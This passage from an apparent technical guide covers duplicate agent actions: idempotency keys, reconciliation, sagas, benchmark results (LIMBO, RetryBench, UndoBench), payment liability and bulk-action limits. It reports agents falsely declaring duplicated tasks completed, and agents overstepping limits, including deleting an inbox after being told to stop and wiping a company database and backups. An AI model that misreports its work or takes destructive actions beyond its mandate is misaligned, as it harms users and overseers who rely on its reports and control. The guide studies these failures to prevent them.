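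Stripe's *Advanced error handling* covers the harder cases. If the first request is still running, a repeat gets a conflict error. The harness should then wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund. If the agent needs to change the amount, the shop must confirm that the original request did not succeed and is not still running before sending the corrected refund with a new key.

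Keys also expire, after which they no longer prevent duplicates. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and uses a 30-day window in version 2. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its billing service. If a refund request times out on Friday and the harness retries it on Monday, a version 1 key may be gone and the customer could be refunded twice, so Stripe tells developers to look up what happened instead of retrying.

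### Choosing what the key stands for

A key works only if every attempt at the same action has the same key and every separate action has a different one. The table compares four choices of key. In the middle column, the agent retries the $40 refund after a lost reply but changes the reason from "item returned" to "customer returned item". In the last column, the customer returns a second, identical $40 item from the same order an hour later.

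| What the key comes from | Retry with a reworded reason | Second item returned |
|---|---|---|
| A new random label for each call | Pays twice | Pays correctly |
| All the arguments | Pays twice | Withholds a refund she is owed |
| The order number | Pays once | Withholds a refund she is owed |
| The return number | Pays once | Pays correctly |

A random key is fine if the harness creates it once per refund and uses it for every attempt. The harness should also save the original request and resend it unchanged, because Stripe would treat a reworded reason as a changed argument and reject the retry.

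The layer that starts the action has to create the key. Stripe's libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries, but a separate call from the harness gets a new key unless the harness supplies the old one. If several layers retry, a key created in the innermost layer prevents duplicates only from that layer's retries.

Pan argues in *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property* that the harness should build the key from the agent's run, the step in the task, the tool and the business object, such as the customer or order. The model should have no part in building the key, because a model that calls a tool again is making a new decision and may not remember the old key. Pan also warns against using a hash of the arguments (a short code computed from them) as the key, because a small change in wording produces a new hash.

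Shahin prefers a key based on the arguments, after software has put them into a standard form. In a later comment, Shahin adds that the tool's author should choose which arguments identify the action and leave out the rest, such as timestamps. For a refund tool that takes a return number, this produces nearly the same key as the one in the table's last row.

Pan's formula is weak here because the chat agent and the email agent have different runs and would send different keys for the same return. Including the run makes sense when nothing in the shop's records identifies the action, as with a one-off message to a customer. But a refund already has a return number, which any agent or cashier can use.

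### Why checking first can't guarantee a single refund

Without a key, the natural approach after a timeout is to check the order and resend the refund only if no refund appears there. This works if the first request has either finished or disappeared. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study separate from the restaurant test, proves that this approach can't always work if the request may take effect at an unknown later time.

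After the timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the request is lost and will never pay the customer, or is waiting in a queue and will pay her later.

1. The agent can act only on what it observes, meaning the timeout and anything it reads afterwards.
2. Suppose it always completes the refund within ten minutes when the request is lost. Then it must send a second request within those ten minutes, since nothing else will pay the customer.
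3. Now suppose the request is slow and takes eleven minutes. For the first ten minutes, the agent observes exactly what it would if the request were lost: a timeout, then an order with no refund on it.
4. It therefore sends the second request in this situation too. A minute later the slow request goes through, and the customer has $80.

The same argument works for any time limit, because the slow request can always take longer. A more capable model has the same problem, since the order contains no sign of the slow request. The agent can avoid the duplicate by never sending a second request, but then the customer gets nothing if the first was lost.

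A known maximum delay solves the problem. If every request takes effect within Δ seconds or not at all, and each new refund appears in the records within λ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds after sending the request and then check the records. Li notes that few services publish such a maximum.

### Why reusing one key can

The second proof depends on two guarantees from the payment service, that it processes at most one refund per key and that it answers repeated requests with the original outcome. The harness sends the refund request with one key and resends it with the same key until it gets an answer.

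1. The original request, any slow copy and every retry have the same key, so at most one of them pays the customer.
2. The harness doesn't stop until the service confirms the refund, so at least one of them pays her.
3. She therefore receives exactly one refund.

The harness doesn't have to determine whether the first request was lost or slow, so the problem in the first proof doesn't arise. For a write with many parts, such as adding 100 rows to a table, the service must also be able to resume where it stopped.

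In real services, these promises hold only in part. The first lasts until the key expires. The second can fail after a general server error. Version 1 of Stripe's API, for example, stores that error and returns it to every retry with the same key. The customer still can't be paid twice under that key, but the retries don't show the harness whether she was paid at all, so someone has to investigate. Version 2 instead tries to finish the failed request.

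### The LIMBO experiments

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how agents handle these situations. It simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out tasks such as announcing a release on two platforms or billing several customers. In most runs, LIMBO caused one of twelve kinds of fault at a chosen write. A request might time out before it ran, time out after it ran, or run late. Other faults delivered a request twice, stopped a batch halfway or returned an ordinary error.

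The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs. A program, rather than a language model, judged the results by comparing the recorded effects with what the task required. The program counted a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it. Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once.

The services are simulated and Li injected the faults, so the duplicate rates show how often a particular fault leads to a duplicate. They don't measure how often real services have such faults. If one refund request in 1,000 were slow and half of those led to duplicates, the shop would pay one refund in 2,000 twice.

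Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated only 0.5% of writes that timed out after taking effect, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated 18%. When a write succeeded but the service returned a general server error, the frontier models duplicated 8% on average and the weaker pair 47%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 accounted for nearly all of the frontier group's duplicates after these errors, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at about 0%.

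The frontier models did much worse when checking couldn't reveal the outcome. They duplicated 56% of writes when the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn announcement and got a timeout. It looked through the latest posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The original then appeared as well, and the agent reported the job as completed.

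GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate with slow requests, 25%, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. In the same LinkedIn task, GPT-6 Astra asked a human operator before trying again, and only one post went out. This is consistent with the first proof because the operator could see information the agent could not.

In LIMBO, when the network delivered a request twice, the six frontier models duplicated 74% of writes. The agent sent one request and received a normal success message, so it had no sign that anything had gone wrong. All six models had nearly the same rate, probably because the rate depended on how many of LIMBO's writes had no protection against repeats.

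LIMBO's refund tool, one of the protected writes, always refunds a whole charge, so a second attempt returns an error. The shop's tool is riskier because it makes partial refunds, so a customer who paid $120 could receive $40 three times.

Li's instruction to act exactly once also made the agents more careful. Without it, duplicates across six models rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for slow requests. The weaker models accounted for most of the first increase. Few shops end every task with such a reminder, so the main results may slightly understate how often agents repeat actions without one.

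### A lookup that can mislead

Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a write had taken effect. When an unprotected write took effect despite a fault, frontier models duplicated it 28% of the time if they could look it up immediately and 31% of the time if it appeared in the records after a delay. The rate was 13% for writes they could not look up.

When the agents had no lookup, they asked the human operator in 87% of cases. When they had one, they usually trusted its result, even if the request was still in progress. The comparison favours asking, because LIMBO's operator always answered correctly and took 15 minutes to reply, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds had gone through. All the writes without a lookup were posts on one simulated platform, so the 13% might not apply to refunds.

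A shop should still let its agent look up refunds, because the frontier models handled lost replies so well by doing this. But the tool's description should state how long a new refund takes to appear and that a missing one may still be in progress. When Li removed the statements about delays from the descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%.

Some agents waited before checking, but not for long enough. In all 123 runs where the request was slow and the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, the agent created a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved records with a known delay, and the agents waited for that delay but didn't allow extra time for the slow request. An email that goes out after 90 seconds and takes up to two minutes to show in the Sent folder may not appear until 210 seconds after the original call, so an agent that waits two minutes from the timeout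 may check too early.

### Adding keys to every write

In LIMBO's original version, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. Li then added keys to every write that wasn't already safe to repeat and described the new argument to the agents. Across four models and eight kinds of fault, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The next table separates the faults in which a write took effect. In the last column, the harness also attached keys automatically and checked before repeating a write.

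| What went wrong | Original tools | Keys available | Keys, with help from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The write succeeded but the reply timed out | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The write succeeded but the service returned a server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The write was still in progress | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

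Agents used a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, with no instruction to do so beyond the tool's description. Most of the remaining duplicates came from the few exceptions. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request created a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries created duplicates. In two more, the agent made a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created duplicates.

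These results support Pan's view that the harness should control the key, but also show that current models rarely replace a key that is still in their context. Claude Opus 5.5 chose sensible keys itself, such as "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" for a release announcement. However, LIMBO's agents kept their conversation throughout a task. After a crash, a model may have no record of its key, and the harness can restore it only from an action ledger, a saved record of each write.

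Li also estimated how much the models and the tools each affected the duplicate rate. For faults that a check could resolve, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation. For slow and repeated requests, the model accounted for only 8%, while the tool's design, mainly whether it accepted a key, accounted for 81%. A shop could therefore expect a better model to prevent most duplicates after lost replies, but it would need a better refund tool to deal with slow requests.

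### Waiting instead of using a key

Li tested the known-delay solution by having the harness wait before it checked and allowed a retry. When every slow request took 90 seconds, only 43% of runs with a 60-second wait finished with exactly one effect. With a 120-second wait, 99% did, and the average run took 3.8 simulated minutes instead of 2.9.

Waiting worked less well when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours:

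| Approach | Runs with exactly one effect | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide for themselves | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Harness waits 15 minutes | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 hour | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available, agents decide | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys attached by the harness | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Even waiting an hour wasn't enough for 18% of the delays. Keys were faster as well as safer, since an agent with a key can retry immediately. The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, and Li added the waiting and key experiments after registering the study's original plan. But the pattern matches what the two proofs predict.

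Waiting is a reasonable substitute for a key if a shop's payment service guarantees that every request finishes or fails within two minutes. Without that guarantee, the shop can't know how long to wait.

### Harnesses and hidden retries

Changing the harness made little difference to the duplicate rate. Li ran some of the same models in three commercial products (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and in a minimal harness built for the study, and the rate ranged from 26% to 30%. Li also tested one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all four with keys on every write, and it created no duplicates.

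A harness can also cause duplicates. When Li added software that retried failed requests without telling the model, as many network libraries do, the share of runs with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%. If the reply to a write was lost, the software repeated the write before the model could check whether the first one had worked. A shop should turn off such retries for its refund tool, or give every attempt at a given refund the same key.

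A guard against duplicates can also increase them. In one version, the model was told that the harness would check before any identical retry. With slow requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The harness's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request still in progress.

### What agents report afterwards

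Agents rarely told anyone about the duplicates. Li examined 1,279 runs that produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. Agents could also list any actions they were unsure about, but in 80% of the runs they reported success and left that list empty.

In many of these cases the agent had no way to know that the action had happened twice. A slow refund might go through after the agent had written its report, and a request that the network delivered twice looks like an ordinary success. A manager who reads only the report on order 1001 would see one $40 refund, so the shop has to compare its refunds with the payment service's records to find the second.

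## Recovering when the outcome of a call is unknown

Suppose the harness sends the $40 refund with an idempotency key, crashes before the reply arrives, and doesn't send the refund again after restarting. The customer can't have received the refund twice, but nobody at the shop knows whether she received it at all. If the request never reached the payment service, she is still waiting for her $40.

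The shop wants to avoid a duplicate refund, know what happened and have the task finished, with the money paid and the refund on the order record. An agent can achieve one of these goals and miss another. If it confirms that the refund failed and then gives up, the shop knows the outcome but the customer isn't paid. If it resends the refund without a key, the customer gets exactly $40 only if the first request happened to fail.

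### Five choices after a timeout

After a timeout, the agent or the harness can retry, look up the refund, wait, ask a person or stop. The best choice depends on what happened to the request, which the timeout doesn't reveal. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that look identical to an agent whose lookup finds nothing: the request failed permanently, it is still running, or it succeeded and the records are out of date. The table applies the paper's scoring to the refund and shows how much the customer ends up with.

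| Choice | The request failed | It is still running | It succeeded but doesn't show yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Retry with a new key or none | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Leave the refund open as unresolved | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Stop and report the refund as done | $0 | $40 | $40 |

The last two choices result in the same payments, but an open entry gives the shop a reason to investigate, while a false report of success doesn't.

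Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the service guarantees that repeating a request with the same key and content has no second effect. Without that guarantee, a retry is justified only if the first request ended without an effect in every situation consistent with what the agent has seen. If the refund could still be in a queue, however unlikely that is, the agent can't justify a retry without the guarantee.

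That rule is sensible for refunds but too strict for some other actions. If an agent is trying to wake an engineer during an outage and can't tell whether its alert went through, it should send the alert again. A duplicate would annoy the engineer for a few seconds, but a missing alert could delay the response by hours.

The slow requests in LIMBO showed the limits of the other choices. A lookup can miss a pending refund, waiting works only if the maximum delay is known, and asking a person helps only if that person can see more than the agent. When none of these is possible and there is no key, the agent should leave the refund open and tell someone, because the customer will probably complain about a missing refund, which the shop can then pay, but may never mention an extra $40.

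### How wording changes the decision

Liu and colleagues put this choice to OpenAI models 1,728 times, using four software tasks such as opening an issue or publishing a release. Each prompt described a timeout, and the model made one decision. In 960 cases, the prompt explained how the service handled keys and gave the key of the original request. Most versions also showed a second key that offered no protection. The right answer was always to retry with the original key.

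GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 40 of 40 cases with every description of the second key that they saw. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions depended heavily on the description:

| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Retried with the wrong key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
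| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The mistake is understandable because "recovery key" sounds like a key meant for recovery, but the prompt stated that a different key gives no protection. The gap persisted with three new phrasings of each kind. Luna reused the right key in 27 of 120 cases when the other key was some sort of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it was a neutral "key string".

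A count of duplicates is a poor measure of recovery. Neither description in the two middle rows led to a duplicate, but with one of them Luna left nearly half the tasks unresolved even though a safe retry was available.

The models answered with reasoning turned off and a 256-token limit, and Liu and colleagues chose the phrases themselves, so these rates don't carry over to a working agent. The harness can easily avoid the weakness by storing the key and attaching it to the retry, so that the model never has to pick between two keys.

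In the other 768 cases, the prompt offered no key and didn't explain how reliable the lookup was. Both models chose "retry" less often when it came first in the list of options. Terra chose it 79% of the time when it came first and 97% when it came later, and GPT-5.4 chose it 56% and 78% of the time. These figures are for prompts that called the evidence "weak", and the pattern was similar without that label. Liu and colleagues don't say which rate is better, but the order of the options shouldn't affect whether a customer gets paid twice.

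A cautious answer to one question is also weak evidence that an agent will be cautious throughout a task. In a supporting test, Sol chose to leave the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls per task, the same model duplicated 65% of the writes whose first request was slow. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that holds back once can still repeat the write a few turns later.

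### Recording the intent before the call

To have the original key after a crash, the harness needs its action ledger, which it updates in this order:

1. It saves the return number, the amount and the key, with the status "in progress".
2. It sends the refund.
3. When the reply arrives, it saves the result and changes the status to "completed".

If the harness wrote the entry only after receiving the reply, a crash between the refund and the entry would leave the shop with no record of the refund.

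When the harness restarts, it goes through the ledger entries still in progress. The crash may have happened before the harness sent the request, or after the payment service paid the customer. The ledger looks the same in both cases, because the shop's database and the payment service are separate systems and can't save their changes in a single step.

The harness therefore has to query the service for the outcome, which is called reconciliation. If the service confirms the payment, the harness marks the entry as completed. If it confirms that the request failed permanently, the harness sends the refund again with the same key. If the service can't determine the outcome, the entry stays open for a person to resolve. If the service accepts keys and this one hasn't expired, the harness can skip the query and resend the refund.

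### Xu's crash tests

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured what each of these parts contributes by removing them from a working system. Xu collected 96 responses from two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and replayed the same proposed actions under ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after a write or a request that arrived twice. The actions added an alert, updated a ticket or moved a case to a new state in a test database, and a separate log recorded what actually happened in the database. The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, and the counts matched in all the planned comparisons.

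| Set-up | Actions repeated | Outcome unclear after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler set-ups | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full system without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

Like the shop at the start of this section, the system without reconciliation never repeated an action, but after a crash it could never determine whether the action had happened.

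Xu also tested the system without its ledger. It still created no duplicates in the 300 trials where Xu counted them. Xu measured recovery in a partly different set of 300 trials, and the system recovered correctly in only 200, compared with all 300 for the full system. In a group of 170 trials where the write had taken effect, the software never had a finished record of it. No duplicates appeared when either the ledger or reconciliation was missing, so the stable keys, together with a database that recognised them, probably prevented duplicates. The system used the ledger and reconciliation to determine what had happened.

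In a later round of trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler set-ups repeated every alert and every ticket update but none of the case transitions. The database checked a case's current state before moving it, so the second request failed. A precondition guard would block a second refund in the same way if the order already showed the first.

Results of 0 or 100 out of 100 are expected when the same program runs many times on 24 written cases. They are good evidence that the mechanism works in this system, but they can't show how often a shop would need it. Xu also built the database the system used to recover, and a real payment service may return less clear responses.

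The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The rates were 3.0 and 20.6 on Windows, which was writing to an external USB drive, and 42 and 319 on Linux. This hardly matters for refunds, because three a second is about 260,000 a day and the typical extra delay on Windows was less than a tenth of a second.

The more serious drawback is that the full system, by design, does not mark an action as completed until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu made that saving step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, although the system had already sent the write. A shop has to decide in advance whether a full disk should stop its refunds or only leave gaps in its records.

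### Agents that can do a task but can't recover

An agent that fails after a fault may have been unable to do the task even without it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a failure to recover by running every task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. Its recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault that succeed, counting only pairs where the normal run succeeded.

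The main study tested two small Llama models on twelve tasks, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and an alert to an engineer. In every faulty run, a write took effect but the reply never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. When the software simply repeated a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of runs ended with a duplicate.

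Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better with this retry loop. They completed about 80% of normal tasks but recovered in only 21% and 22% of the cases they could handle. A more capable model can do little to help when the software around it repeats the write automatically.

Sending a key with every write raised the small models' recovery rate only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and with just twelve tasks that difference could be chance. The gain was small mainly because only three of the twelve services recognised keys. Sah and colleagues then added support for keys to all twelve and retested the two larger models. None of the 960 runs with a fault produced a duplicate, and the recovery rate was 97.2%, compared with 33.2% for the same models when only some services recognised keys.

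That left 21 failures among 762 tasks that the agents could do without a fault. In 17 of them, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had made any tool call, so keys could not help. In the other four, the service recognised the repeated request and made no second change, but the model then wrote an empty or unreadable call for the next step and the task remained unfinished.

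Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. When the request failed before changing anything, the plain retry loop recovered in 78.4% of cases, with no duplicates among the agents that could do the task. When a write with several parts stopped halfway, neither the plain loop nor the version with the original keys ever recovered. A key attached to each call can't repair a half-finished change because it can only prevent that call from being repeated.

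A version that checked the current state before retrying recovered from 25.9% of these interruptions. All the recoveries were in one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In another task, the version-control program Git kept failing because the interruption had left a lock file behind, and knowing this didn't help because the agent had no permitted way to fix it.

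In one set of runs with lost replies, checking first succeeded in every task the agent could normally do, partly because every write had taken effect. With seven of the twelve services, the agent had no way to check, so it left the write alone, and the benchmark counted this as a recovery. If the request itself had been lost, the same choice would have left the customer without her refund.

### Offsetting what has already happened

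During reconciliation, the agent may find that a task is half done and can't be finished. Suppose a customer exchanges her $40 item for a $55 one. The agent reserves the new item and charges her $15, but no courier will deliver to her address.

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a remedy for databases that they called a saga. The designer splits a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ that offsets it. If the steps up to Tₖ succeed and the next one fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cₖ to C₁. Here it refunds the $15 and then releases the reserved item.

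Compensation adds a second action but doesn't erase the first. If a shop charges a customer twice and then refunds her, she may still have been short of money for several days or paid an overdraft fee, and the refund covers neither. This is a good reason for LIMBO's rule of counting a duplicate even when the agent later reverses it.

A double refund is harder to offset than a double charge. The shop can return money on its own, but to recover an extra $40 refund it has to charge the customer again, and she may refuse or the payment may fail.

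The shop also has to know what happened before it compensates. If the harness refunds the $15 charge without confirming that it went through, the shop may pay out money it never received. The compensating refund can time out like any other write, so it needs its own key and ledger entry. UndoBench's list of faults includes one during compensation, but Sah and colleagues didn't test it. They also left sagas out of their comparison because their agents had no prepared reverse actions.

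Two newer systems build these ideas into the software that runs agents. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It keeps the state of the plan outside the models' conversations, has separate agents check the results, and compensates for completed steps if a later one fails. When a write can be delayed, Atomix (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) holds it until it is safe to carry out. It tracks other writes so that it can compensate for them if the task fails.

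Holding back an action is better than compensating for it later, when possible, because nobody has to apologize for an email that was never sent. In the exchange, such a system could hold the confirmation email until a courier had accepted the parcel. It couldn't hold back the courier booking if the email had to include the tracking number. A delay also gives conditions more time to change after the system checks them, so it should check the preconditions again when it sends the write.

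For some actions, no second action comes close to restoring the earlier state:

- A customer can't unread an email, and a correction doesn't retrieve personal data that went to the wrong person.
- An alert that woke an engineer has already woken her. Sah and colleagues class this task as irreversible, along with a broadcast to other systems.
- A deleted record is gone if there is no backup, and even a backup lacks the changes made since.
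- A cryptocurrency payment comes back only if the recipient returns it. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on someone else. UndoBench classes an international wire transfer as an action the agent can compensate for. That works in a simulation, but a real recipient may have already withdrawn the money. In a saga, steps like these belong at the end, after everything that might fail and any approval the shop requires.

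### Who bears the loss

If the shop's agent pays a customer $80 instead of the $40 she was owed and she won't return the extra, the shop loses $40 unless it can recover the money from her or from a supplier. It is less clear who bears the loss when a customer's own shopping agent buys something she didn't want.

Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three can be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that banks have the same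 difficulty, because they may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to create that connection. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, the payment mandate covers paying for it, and a digital fingerprint of the merchant's offer links the two. If the user is present, she signs the final purchase herself. Otherwise, she signs limits in advance, and the agent signs a purchase that has to fit them. Ordinary software then checks that the purchase is within the limits, without using a language model. The merchant and the payment companies issue signed receipts.

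In a dispute, these records can prove what the user signed, what the merchant offered and what each company accepted. An instruction not to buy a shirt should have produced no mandate, and without one the retailer could have refused the order.

The records can't prove that the signed limits matched what the user wanted, because the agent drafts those limits from its own understanding of the task. If a user asks for one $40 lamp but the agent writes "lamps, up to $80" and the user signs without noticing, buying two lamps is within the limits. AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence for deciding who is liable, but the specification leaves dispute resolution to others.

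One of its rules also creates the same trade-off as the refund. After presenting a set of advance limits, the agent may not present another until it receives a rejection of the first. This is meant to stop it from using one permission for several different purchases. If the rejection gets lost, an agent that obeys the rule can't try again, so the customer is safe from a duplicate but doesn't get her lamp.

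US consumer law has separate rules for bank accounts and credit cards. For bank accounts, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* quotes the definition of such a transfer as one that another person starts "without actual authority to initiate the transfer" and that brings the consumer no benefit. A customer who connected an agent to her account gave it authority to start some transfers. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes a payment is authorised if the customer gave the agent her payment credentials, even if the payment went beyond what she intended.

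Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card purchase also counts as authorised if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that others could reasonably believe it was authorised. Goodwin says that this "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, and that the Act separately gives cardholders a right to dispute purchases of goods. In practice, that right could matter more than whether the agent had authority, though it may not help someone who received exactly what the agent ordered.

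The word "arguably" matters because these rules date from when a person held the card. Suppose a customer asks for one lamp, and her agent loses the reply to its first order and buys a second. On Goodwin's reading, the bank could treat both purchases as authorised. An AP2 mandate for a single lamp would be strong evidence that she agreed to only one, but Regulation E was not written with such records in mind, and it is unclear how much weight they would have. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection and lead to lawsuits.

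Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that researchers argue nobody is currently required to repay losses from an AI agent's mistakes. In practice, the customer bears those losses. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* likewise warns that banks hold customers responsible for an agent's wrong purchase, although the only expert it cites runs a company that sells identity checks. The article names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against such errors.

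Some banks' terms now cover requests made by AI agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from November 24, 2026, the bank may treat requests from a customer's third-party AI tool as if the customer had made them. Such terms don't settle what the law requires. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto their customers.

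Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also have NIST, the national standards institute, identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. As Luitel points out in Fortune, the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved, so the buyer of the unwanted shirt could still have three accurate records and no proof that connects them.

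## Bulk actions, loops and rate limits

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay a $40 goodwill refund to any customer whose parcel arrives late. A courier strike delays 500 parcels, and the agent pays all 500 customers in one afternoon. Each refund follows the policy, goes to the right person and has its own idempotency key, so a guard that checks one call at a time would approve them all, even though together they cost the shop $20,000 that no manager decided to spend.

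To catch this, the shop needs a limit on the total, such as a maximum number of refunds per hour or a maximum amount refunded per day.

### Many targets, no progress or one huge quantity

In a bulk action, an agent does the same thing to many distinct targets, like the 500 customers. It can delete 1,000 files, for example, with 1,000 calls or with one command that covers a whole folder.

In a loop, the agent keeps making calls without getting closer to its goal. Shahin's agent, which got stuck and created seven empty documents, is a small example. A loop can be expensive even if it changes nothing, because an agent that looks up order 1001 a thousand times still runs up a bill for the model. An idempotency key prevents a loop from paying the same refund again, but it doesn't stop the loop.

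An agent can also do far too much to a single target in one call, as Lobstar Wilde did when it sent a stranger all its tokens.

These cases need different safeguards. A limit of 60 calls an hour slows down the loop and the 1,000 separate deletions, but doesn't stop the command that deletes the folder or the transfer that empties the wallet. Software that looks for loops would miss the 500 goodwill refunds, because every call is different and succeeds. An agent can also combine the faults, for example by starting again at the top of the customer list each time it crashes.

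### The order of 18,000 cups of water

Galileo's guide to OWASP's tool-misuse category opens with an AI agent at the fast-food chain Taco Bell that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session. News reports don't support the guide's claims that this was "loop amplification", in which an agent repeats a tool call without limit, or that the company shut down its entire AI ordering system.

According to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*, a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water and seemingly crashed the system. Jalopnik's *18,000 Waters In One Order Causes Taco Bell To Pause AI Drive-Through* notes that the Wall Street Journal called this "trolling", and IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* says the customer wanted to get past the AI. So this was one request for a huge quantity, made by a person, and none of these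 accounts describes an AI that ordered one cup 18,000 times.

Taco Bell did not announce a shutdown either. Its chief digital and technology officer, Dane Mathews, said he would think carefully about where to use the AI and might not use it at drive-throughs. By then the chain had introduced it at more than 500 restaurants and counted two million successful orders.

The BBC describes something like a loop in a different clip, where a man ordered a large Mountain Dew and the AI kept asking what he would like to drink with it. Galileo may have merged the two stories.

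A maximum quantity would have been enough to catch the water order. If the system had handed any order of more than 20 drinks to an employee, the customer would have reached a person, which is apparently what he wanted. A limit on the number of calls would not have helped, because the whole order fits in one call. Software that monitors only tool calls would have more trouble catching the problem in the Mountain Dew clip, because an AI can repeat a question without calling a tool.

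### Mass deletion and runaway bills

The deletion of Summer Yue's email is one of the better-documented bulk actions because she described it herself on X. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her posts, in which she says she told the agent to stop but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her real inbox was much bigger than the test inbox, and her instruction to wait for approval seems to have been lost when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's memory. A limit of 20 deletions an hour, enforced by the mail software, would not have depended on the agent's memory and would have given her time to reach the computer.

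Other deletions happened too fast for anyone to intervene. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took seconds, according to Halamish and Tokarev, who cite the Guardian. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case and gives the time as nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A model usually needs a second or more to write a call, so a few commands or a script probably deleted most of those files. A limit on calls would have made little difference, but a limit on the number of files deleted could have helped.

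Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Both stories deserve less weight than Yue's first-hand account because their headlines use "allegedly" and "reportedly".

Mass messaging is harder to trace. Halamish and Tokarev sort real-world damage into deletion, disruption, hidden corruption and financial harm, and an agent mistakenly emailing 10,000 customers wouldn't clearly fit any of these categories.

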